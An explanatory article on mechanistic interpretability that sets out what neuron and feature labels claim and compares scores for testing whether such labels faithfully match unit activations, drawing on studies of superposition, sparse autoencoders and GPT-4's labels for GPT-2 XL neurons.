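# Measuring whether explanations of neurons and features are faithful

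## What an explanation of a neuron claims

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Each entry in a list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights that determine these values, but nobody decides what a given neuron is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, attempt to work this out afterwards. Their explanation of a neuron is usually a short phrase, such as "days of the week" or "dog snouts".

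Someone who explains a neuron with a phrase may mean several things by it. An experiment can support one of these meanings without supporting the others, so we need terms to tell them apart.

### Neurons, directions and units

Write $h(x)$ for the list of $d$ activations that a layer produces on input $x$. Each input is then a point in a $d$-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Looking at a neuron means reading off one coordinate of that point. One can just as well take a weighted sum of all the coordinates,

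$$a(x) = v \cdot h(x),$$

where the vector $v$ picks out a direction in the space. If a layer has two neurons with activations 2 and 1, the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ has activation $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the word "unit" for any scalar function of the network's input, which covers neurons and directions alike, and "unit" has that sense from here on.

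A layer has infinitely many directions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard reason for studying those of individual neurons. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the neurons' directions different from all others and gives training some incentive to line meaningful properties up with them. Other parts of a network have no such step. For example, one could multiply every word embedding (the vector that stands for a word) by an invertible matrix and multiply the following weights by its inverse. The network would behave exactly the same with entirely different coordinates, so there is no point in asking what the third coordinate of an embedding means.

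### Why the choice of unit is in dispute

Even where neurons have this special status, many are hard to describe briefly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemantic neurons as those that fire in response to many unrelated features. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. A neuron that fires on both cats and cars would be polysemantic.

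The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along each neighbour and as about $-0.81$ along each of the other two. A ReLU removes the negative values, but the network has to tolerate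 the 0.31 or filter it out some other way, and this interference is worth accepting only when features are rarely present. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger layers have room for far more features.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because the features cannot each have a neuron to themselves. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument. But Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks, and polysemantic neurons do not prove that a layer has more features than neurons. Neurons would also look polysemantic if a layer had no more features than neurons but represented them at an angle to the neurons. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) built the method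 in *The Local Interaction Basis* on that assumption.

The most common response is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the usual form, which in the present notation is

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

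The left-hand equation turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$, and training pushes most entries of $f$ to zero on any one input. The right-hand equation rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from the few nonzero entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and each entry of $f$ is the activation of one dictionary feature. An SAE therefore replaces the layer's neurons with a larger set of new units.

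Dictionary features are largely different from the network's neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared a random sample of features from a dictionary of about a million with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. This shows that the two sets differ, but not which of them, if either, matches how the network computes.

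### The forms an explanation takes

A text label is the most familiar form of explanation and the easiest to use, but its meaning is less definite than it looks. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Some were ambiguous. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves open whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the labels contained the words "related to". To test such a phrase, Huang and colleagues first had to turn it into a set of strings, and choosing which strings to include meant deciding what the label meant.

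Other researchers show the dataset passages or images that activate the unit most and let readers put the explanation into words. For image networks, they may also show a feature visualisation, which is a synthetic picture optimised to activate the unit strongly. Both methods show only strong activations, so the viewer has to guess how the unit behaves at lower ones. An explanation can also describe the unit's effect on the output by listing the words that become more probable when someone amplifies the unit. Or it can describe the unit's position in a graph, stating which features in the previous layer drive it and which features in the next layer it drives.

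### Three separate claims

Most labels amount to an **input claim**, the claim that the unit is active on inputs of a certain kind and on no others. *SAGE* (2025), a system that proposes and tests labels for SAE features, defines its whole task as finding an accurate description of the input patterns that activate a feature. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise set aside explanations of a unit's output. Evidence counts against an input claim if it shows the unit inactive on an input that fits the label, or active on one that does not. Huang and colleagues found both kinds of error for a neuron labelled "days of the week", which was inactive on an instance of "Thursday" and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

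A **role claim** concerns what the unit does to later computation. It is refuted if changing the unit's activation while the network runs does not produce the predicted change in later layers or in the output. Readers tend to move from an input claim to a role claim without noticing, assuming that a unit that detects a topic also makes the model talk about it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition and that promotes the concept of war. The feature helps to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but nobody could infer its effect from its inputs alone, or its inputs from its effect. The same team amplified features and asked a language model to pick, from three sets of generated text, the one that matched a given description.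 For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, the model chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on strongly activating inputs and 56% of the time with descriptions based on the vocabulary that the feature's direction favours. Chance is 33%. So descriptions based on inputs do carry some information about outputs, but less than descriptions based on the favoured vocabulary.

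In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write separate descriptions of the inputs and the output effects of 250 SAE features in a small Gemma model. Both descriptions passed the team's tests for 215 features, and in 70.7% of those the input and output meanings were not equivalent. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes place names such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". This figure depends heavily on how finely one distinguishes meanings. Liu and colleagues count a change of meaning in a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "enacted" and "statutes", but not in one that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". It is hard to see much difference between these two cases. The 7% of features for which they could establish no connection at all are less open to argument. One of these responds to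 the word "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst".

A feature can affect a model's output without promoting the word it is active on. Arad and colleagues report a feature that is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it after a neutral prompt barely raised the probability of "primary" and its variants, and they give it an output score of 0.000005, compared with 0.81 for a feature that promotes "hair". But when they amplified the "primary" feature strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, much as it might after reading "primary". The score missed this effect because it measured whether the feature promoted "primary" and its variants.

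The **basis claim** is that this set of directions is the right one to divide the layer into. People rarely state it, but anyone who explains a layer neuron by neuron, or feature by feature, relies on it. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures. Suppose a layer has two neurons that compute $u_1 = c + k$ and $u_2 = c - k$, where $c$ is the amount of cat in an image and $k$ is the amount of car. The label "cats or cars" is correct for $u_1$, and changing $u_1$ has a real effect on the output. But the description is poor, because a later neuron that detects cats has to compute $(u_1 + u_2)/2$ and one that detects cars has to compute $(u_1 - u_2)/2$. In terms of $c$ and $k$, each later neuron would depend on one quantity instead of two.

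No single input can refute a basis claim, since both descriptions fit every activation of the layer equally well. The evidence has to come from comparison, by showing that another set of directions gives units with simpler labels or fewer connections, or leaves out directions along which the layer varies but which don't affect later layers. Researchers disagree about what makes one set better, because the field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. The definition is also hard to apply to a given network because it refers to networks that may never have been trained.

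### Encoded and used

Suppose a layer contains a neuron $u$ that takes the value 1 when the input is French and 0 otherwise. The next layer computes $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the vector of activations that includes $u$. Every weight in the column of $W$ that multiplies $u$ is zero, and $u$ has no other outgoing connections.

The label "French text" makes no errors in either direction, so a classifier that sees only $u$ identifies French perfectly. Setting $u$ to zero on a French passage, or to 1 on an English one, changes neither $z$ nor anything after it. The input claim is therefore true, even though the unit has no effect. A trained network is unlikely to contain a unit with exactly no effect, but weights close to zero would have nearly the same result. The experiment on $u$ doesn't show that the network ignores the language of its input, since other neurons may carry the same information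 and have a large influence.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, drew this distinction between information a neuron encodes and information the model uses, and did so for real models. Earlier work had trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a grammatical property such as tense or gender from the activations, and had then ranked neurons by how useful they were to the probe. A probe would rank the French neuron first. Antverg and Belinkov instead changed the activations, mainly in a multilingual version of the language model BERT, whose layers represent each word with 768 numbers. In most settings they could set about 400 of the 768 to zero in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing the model to predict more words incorrectly.

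These hundreds of neurons may still have a role, as another of their results suggests. Setting 50 highly ranked neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 to zero produced errors on 1% of words. Shifting the same 50 neurons towards the values typical of the other gender produced errors on 49%, and in 37% of all cases the model predicted the right word in a different grammatical form. So these neurons can affect the output, and setting them to zero had little effect either because zero was an uninformative value or because the remaining neurons made up for the loss. By contrast, no value given to the French neuron would change the output.

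### Faithful and plausible

Each of the three claims can be convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

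Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about explanations of single predictions, but the same confusion can arise with neuron labels. A label written from a unit's ten strongest examples will usually look right beside those examples. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. For units, this rules out asking people whether a label seems good, but people can still help with the test in ways that don't require them to judge the explanation. For example, a person can decide whether a sentence is in French so that an experimenter can compare the answer with the unit's activation, or predict an activation and then learn whether the prediction was right.

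They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will find a counterexample. Taken literally, "all and only French text" is false of nearly any real neuron with that label, so the useful question is how often the label fails and on which inputs. Most of the measurements below therefore return a number rather than a yes-or-no answer.

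| Kind of measurement | What the experimenter does | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a label to activations | Compares the unit's activations with the inputs that the label covers, or with activations that a language model predicts from the label | Input claim |
| Intervening on the unit | Sets the activation to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and looks for the predicted change in the output | Role claim |
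| Ranking a layer's directions | Computes how strongly later layers respond to each direction | Role claim, as to the size of the effect; basis claim, for the set as a whole |
| Counting interactions | Finds how many connections between features in adjacent layers the network needs to keep its performance | Basis claim |
| Asking people to predict activations | Shows people synthetic or strongly activating images and asks which new image activates the unit more | Input claim, for explanations that consist of pictures |

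## Matching a label to the inputs that activate a unit

To test an input claim, a researcher records the unit's activation on a collection of inputs, separately decides which inputs fit the label, and compares the two lists. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies with seemingly very different evaluations and found that nearly all of them follow this procedure. They call the shared form NeuronEval and used it to work out which ways of comparing the lists are reliable.

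### Two vectors and a score

An evaluation compares a unit with a label on $n$ inputs, which may be images, passages or single tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). The **activation vector** $a$ lists the unit's activation on each input. The **concept vector** $c$ lists the probability that the label fits each input. If three of four people say that an image shows a dog, the image's entry in the concept vector for "dog" is 0.75. The evaluation is a function $s(a, c)$ that returns a number, which should be higher for better labels.

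Several common scores need yes-or-no values, so researchers first binarise both vectors. For activations they usually pick a percentage, such as 5%, and replace the top 5% of values with 1 and the rest with 0. For the concept vector they round at 0.5. Writing $B$ for this step, $B(a) \cdot B(c)$ is the number of inputs on which the unit is active and the label fits, $\|B(a)\|_1$ is the number on which the unit is active, and $\|B(c)\|_1$ is the number that the label covers. This gives three scores:

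$$\text{recall} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\|B(a)\|_1}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\|B(c)\|_1},$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\|B(a)\|_1 + \|B(c)\|_1 - B(a)\cdot B(c)}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and have the label, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. Activating inputs without the label and labelled inputs that don't activate the unit both lower it. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two scores always rank labels in the same order.

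Pearson correlation needs no binarising:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\sum_i (a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each vector. It is 1 when the activations rise and fall exactly in line with the label and 0 when there is no linear relation.

Each formula describes evaluations that people were already using. In perhaps the most common design, which Zhou and colleagues used in 2015, raters look at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. This measures recall, because the raters never see an image on which the neuron is inactive, and it saves labeling the other inputs. Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured precision by generating images from the label and checking whether the neuron was active on them. Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) computes IoU pixel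 by pixel between a neuron's activations and the objects that people have marked in a dataset. The language-model studies described below use correlation and F1.

Papers differ in which quantity they call precision and which they call recall. Here the label is the prediction and the unit's activity is the truth. If the unit is instead treated as a classifier for the label, precision and recall swap. Zhou and colleagues called their score precision because they treated the unit as the classifier.

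After choosing a formula, an evaluator still has three decisions to make. The first is whether the concept vector comes from people, an existing labelled dataset or another model. The second is whether to compare over whole inputs, tokens or pixels. The third is which inputs to use, preferably not the data that someone used to write the label. The choice of dataset can change the conclusion. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and an entirely different one on another. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect this also happened because the BERT study looked only at strongly activating inputs, and so in effect measured only recall.

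### A pet neuron and a rare one

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate how the scores differ with an imagined neuron that is active only on pets, and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron's binarised activation vector is $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The concept vector for "dog" is $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$, and the one for "animal" is all ones. The correlations in the last column are calculated from these vectors.

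| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall doesn't penalize a label for being too broad, so it is perfect for "animal" as well as for "pet". Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat" because it doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. Only IoU and correlation identify "pet" as the best match. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because that label fits every input, so its standard deviation is zero.

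This neuron is active on half of the images, but real units, especially SAE features, are often active on far fewer inputs. If a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens and its label covers those 100 and 100 others, half of the label's predictions of activity are wrong, so precision is 0.5. IoU is also 0.5, and the correlation is 0.71. But accuracy, the share of tokens on which the label and unit agree, is 99.9%, because the label correctly predicts that the unit is inactive on the other 99,800.

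A label that fits no token would also have an accuracy of 99.9%, since it would be wrong on only the 100 active tokens. If the unit were active on 10,000 tokens and the label covered those and 10,000 others, accuracy would drop to 90%, while precision and IoU would still be 0.5. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on how rarely the unit is active.

### Removing labels and adding them

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these examples into two tests for any score. Both start from a unit and its correct label. In the **missing-labels test**, they change each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the **extra-labels test**, they change random 0s to 1s until the label covers about twice as many inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. After rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1, they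 count any decrease of more than 0.001 as a drop. A score passes if it drops for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

The tests covered both real and simulated units. The real units came from eight settings, which included hidden and final layers of image and language models. The simulated units matched their labels perfectly and were active on between half of the inputs and one in 10,000. Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve as the threshold on the concept vector changes.

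Recall failed the extra-labels test because its value didn't fall for any unit. AUC and balanced accuracy also failed this test. AUC is the chance that a random activating input has a higher label value than a random inactive one, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones. Precision and MAD, the mean activation on labelled inputs minus the mean activation on the rest, failed the missing-labels test. Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, did badly on both tests. Two other scores gave inconclusive results.

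Most of these failures have the same cause as the 99.9% above. Suppose a unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of the inputs and its label is perfect, and we then add random inputs to the label until it covers twice as many. Accuracy falls by $\gamma$, and AUC falls by $\gamma / (2(1-\gamma))$. For a unit that is active on one input in a thousand, the drops are 0.001 and 0.0005, too small to distinguish a perfect label from one that is wrong on half the inputs it covers. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever $\gamma$ is. MAD has the same problem in the missing-labels test, because removing half of the labels moves a few activating inputs into the much larger unlabelled group, where they hardly change the average if the unit is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues found that on units active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall dropped clearly in the extra-labels test. Recall and precision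 fail because each formula leaves out one kind of error.

The scores that pass all ignore, or nearly ignore, the inputs on which the unit is inactive and the label doesn't fit. The formulas for IoU and F1 leave those inputs out. Correlation nearly ignores them when the unit and its label are both rare. For yes-or-no vectors, correlation is then close to $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$, which explains the rare unit's correlation of 0.71, since its precision was 0.5 and its recall was 1.

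Someone who labels a dog neuron "animal" adds cats and horses, whereas the extra-labels test adds arbitrary pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also argue that familiar mistakes make a label either too broad or too narrow. For example, "bird" is too broad for a neuron that is active only on flying birds, and a label that names one meaning of a polysemantic neuron is too narrow. They present the two tests as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score a great deal without making the label any better or worse. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the mean first.

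### Units whose function is known

A score could pass both tests and still rank a wrong label above the right one. To check for this, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they knew in advance, such as neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, which training assigns to categories. They scored every pairing of these units with a list of labels and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. Few pairs are correct (1,000 out of a million for 1,000 units and 1,000 labels), so they summarised each ranking by its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair outranks every wrong one and close to 0 for random guessing.

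The last column of the table gives these results, averaged over several image and language models. The other two columns give the percentage of real units whose score dropped in the tests described above.

| Score | Missing-labels test | Extra-labels test | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
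| F1 and IoU | 93.7% and 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |

The numbers in the last column describe the scores, not the labels, so 0.877 doesn't mean that a label had a correlation of 0.877 with a neuron. By this measure correlation is the best choice and recall is among the worst, as in the other tests. The tests disagree about precision, which fails the missing-labels test badly but ranks known labels almost as well as IoU does. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that IoU and F1 do worse than correlation because binarising discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

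They also warn against relying too heavily on this comparison, because training forces final-layer neurons to match categories that people chose, and hidden neurons may behave differently. The argument from rarity is stronger because it follows from the formulas and holds for any kind of unit.

Correlation falls from the top of the table to nearly the bottom when it is computed on a top-and-random sample, in which half the inputs are those that activate the unit most and half are drawn at random. This result matters most for the history of the field because the best-known study of neuron labels used this kind of sample.

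### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues replaced the human labeller with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 received passages in which a given neuron was active and wrote an explanation of the neuron. Given only this explanation and some text, a language model then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token. The explanation's simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In NeuronEval's terms, the predictions are the concept vector.

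The method was appealing because it could explain more neurons than people could label by hand. Bills and colleagues released explanations for some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Most of the scores were low. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a web page about the study, they also fell in deeper layers, although the top-and-random version of the score looked more encouraging. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which Bills and colleagues took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covers most of what strongly activates the neuron.

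Researchers have also tried adjusting a unit to fit its explanation. They started from a random direction in activation space and had a model explain it. They then used the gradient of the explanation's score to adjust the direction so that the explanation fitted better, and repeated both steps. This can find units that are easier to label, but it can't show that those units matter to the network, because the procedure selects directions by how well a label predicts their activations.

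Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 1,700 best-scored explanations and built two sets of sentences to expose errors in each. To find inputs that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. To find inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

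The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. On average, a neuron was inactive on about a third of the examples its label covered, and the label missed half of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron labeled "color-related words" was active in a sentence about a violet and pink sky, but it was also active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery and inactive on "magenta". The labels did carry information, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00. Labels with higher simulation scores didn't have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), although one would expect a weak relation among labels that all score between 0.8 and 1.

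Huang and colleagues tested whether the labels describe groups of neurons better than single ones. They took up to 16 neurons with similar explanations and trained a probe to predict from their activations whether the text fitted the label. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16, but a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the probe more neurons, and choosing ones with similar explanations added little.

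The explanations score poorly partly because of how Huang and colleagues defined success. They counted any activation above zero as active, whereas GPT-4 had written its explanations from strongly activating text, so a label that correctly describes only the strong activations loses recall. Precision depends on GPT-3.5's examples, which give a rare word the same weight as a common one. A label for colour words could therefore score badly on a list that includes unusual colours, even if the neuron is active on most mentions of colour in ordinary text. Both choices are reasonable if the claim is that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that fit the label, but less reasonable if the label is meant to summarise typical behaviour.

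### Why top-and-random samples hide broad labels

It may seem odd that a label with a simulation score above 0.8 can be wrong about a third of the inputs it covers. Huang and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. All five top passages contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can only show up if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share $q$ of the corpus does, the probability of that is

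$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q.$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the false label scores as high as the true one in about 99.5% of samples. The false label's precision, measured on examples that fit it, is 0.5 because half of those examples contain "2001".

A larger sample of the same kind can still fail to show that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested top-and-random sampling with 50 inputs, 25 from the strongest activations and 25 chosen at random. For the rare unit described earlier, which is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens and has a label that also covers 100 others, such a sample contains 25 tokens on which the label is right and, on average, 25 × 0.001 = 0.025 tokens on which it is wrong. Correct and false predictions of activity are equally common in the full data, but in the sample the correct ones are about a thousand times as common. The score therefore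 comes close to measuring recall alone, which doesn't fall when a label is too broad.

Researchers oversample strong activations because 50 tokens drawn uniformly would probably include none on which the unit is active, leaving the correlation undefined. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers can correct for this by weighting the tokens. In the example, each of the 25 top tokens would stand for 4 tokens in the full data and each of the 25 random tokens for 4,000. The estimated number of false predictions is then right on average, but any single estimate depends on whether the random tokens happen to include a false prediction. A reliable estimate therefore still needs many more random inputs, or inputs chosen because the label covers them, as in the test by Huang and colleagues.

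### Generated test inputs

An experimenter can also use a generative model to make inputs that fit a rare label. This is convenient for image networks, because a text-to-image model can turn "a dog" into any number of dog pictures. Several evaluations since 2023 compare a unit's activation on generated inputs with its activation on an ordinary dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues show that such evaluations favour narrow labels, because they treat every image in the ordinary dataset as lacking the concept.

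Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 images in the ordinary dataset show pets. The pet neuron, which has activation 1 on pets and 0 on everything else, then has an average activation of 0.01 on the dataset. To test the label "dog", the experimenter generates 100 pictures of dogs. The neuron's average activation on these is 1, so the mean activation difference is 0.99. To test the label "pet", the experimenter generates 100 pictures of various pets, and the difference is again 0.99, so the score doesn't distinguish the right label from one that is too narrow.

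Switching to IoU doesn't solve the problem. The neuron is active on 200 images, the 100 generated ones and the 100 pets in the dataset, but only the generated ones count as labelled. IoU is therefore 0.5 even for the correct label, "pet", because the concept vector is missing half of its true labels. This is why researchers who use generated inputs tend to choose scores like MAD, which hardly react to missing labels. For the same reason, those scores can't be used to detect a label that is too narrow.

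Generated inputs can measure only precision, meaning whether the unit is active when the label fits. To measure recall, people or a model must judge whether the label fits existing inputs that activate the unit. Huang and colleagues combined the two methods. Alternatively, a second model can judge whether the label fits each input, including those that were not generated.

### How many inputs are enough

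A label that scores best on one dataset might not score best on another. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, approached this problem by comparing labelling with supervised learning. Labelling a neuron means searching a set of possible labels for the one that best fits the neuron on a sample of inputs, much as supervised learning searches a set of possible models for the one that best fits human labels on a training set. Yan and colleagues therefore adapted long-standing statistical methods for bounding the difference between performance on a sample and performance on the whole population.

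Let $N$ be the number of candidate labels. For a given score, let $r(\delta)$ be a margin such that one label's measured score differs from its true value by more than $r(\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. If the inputs are an independent random sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured scores of all $N$ labels are within $r(\delta/N)$ of their true values. The true score of the label with the highest measured score is then at most $2r(\delta/N)$ below the highest true score in the set. In the worst case, the selected label's measured score is too high by $r(\delta/N)$ and the best label's is too low by the same amount.

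For accuracy, recall, precision and IoU, the margin has the same form,

$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

and the scores differ in $m$, the number of inputs that count. For accuracy $m$ is the whole sample. For recall it is the number of inputs on which the unit is active, for precision the number that the label covers, and for IoU the number that are in either group. (Yan and colleagues treat the unit as the classifier, so they use the names precision and recall the other way round.)

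Suppose there are 50,000 images, 1,000 candidate labels and $\delta = 0.05$, and the unit counts as active on its top 5% of images, which is 2,500. The margin is then 0.01 for accuracy, 0.046 for recall and at most 0.046 for IoU. For the precision of a label that fits one image in a thousand, $m$ is only 50 and the margin is 0.33. The guarantee is then useless, because it allows the chosen label to be up to 0.65 worse than the best one. The number of candidates matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm. Going from 1,000 labels to 20,000 raises the margin for accuracy from 0.010 to 0.012. In simulations with a concept of frequency 0.001, Yan and colleagues likewise found that the errors of precision and AUC shrank much more slowly than those of the other scores as the sample grew.

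Accuracy has the smallest margin, but it is also one of the scores that failed both tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. Both can be true because the bound limits only how far a measured score can be from its true value. It doesn't show whether the score is worth measuring. The result that Yan and colleagues describe as a guarantee of faithfulness holds only for a chosen score and a chosen list of labels. If every label on the list is poor, the procedure reliably finds the least poor one. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source as the sample, so it wouldn't have prevented the misleading results with BERT, where the meaning changed from one dataset to another.

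Yan and colleagues also measured stability directly, using the bootstrap. They drew a new sample of the same size from the original inputs, with replacement, so some inputs appeared several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times, ran the labelling method on each sample, and counted how often each label won. To get a set of plausible labels instead of a single best guess, they then added labels from most to least frequent until the set accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

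In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Network Dissection gave a unit its most frequent label in 79% of runs on average. CLIP-Dissect, which finds labels with a model trained to match images to text, did so in 67%. In ConvNeXt, a newer image network, the averages were 28% for Network Dissection and 54% for CLIP-Dissect. So many units would probably have received a different label if the researchers had drawn different images.

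Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. If labels in the set won 95 of the 100 runs, a label outside it won at most 5, which is unlikely for the right label if it usually wins. The proof assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin in true score. It also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, all of the runs would be biased in the same way, and the wrong label would look stable.

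### Several labels for one unit

The bootstrap may return several labels for a unit because there is too little data to decide between them, or because the unit is polysemantic. A polysemantic unit has several correct labels, and each scores badly on its own. Suppose a unit is active equally often on three unrelated kinds of input. A label for one kind has a precision of 1, but its recall and IoU are 1/3. A label vague enough to cover all three kinds will usually cover much else and lose precision. Only the combined label "A or B or C" can score 1 on all three measures.

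In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes such combinations. A language model first drafts long explanations from strongly activating passages, keeping every plausible pattern. It then splits the drafts into single conditions, each of the form "this neuron activates when ...". The system groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group. A language model then rewrites each chosen explanation up to five times, given the simulation scores of earlier versions. The system keeps the best-scoring candidate from each round.

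The system found an average of about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and a little over two in the smaller Gemma and Qwen models. Rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 5 of the Llama model, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. These gains are relative to the same system without the rewriting step, so they show that feedback improves the wording, but not that several labels predict a neuron better than one.

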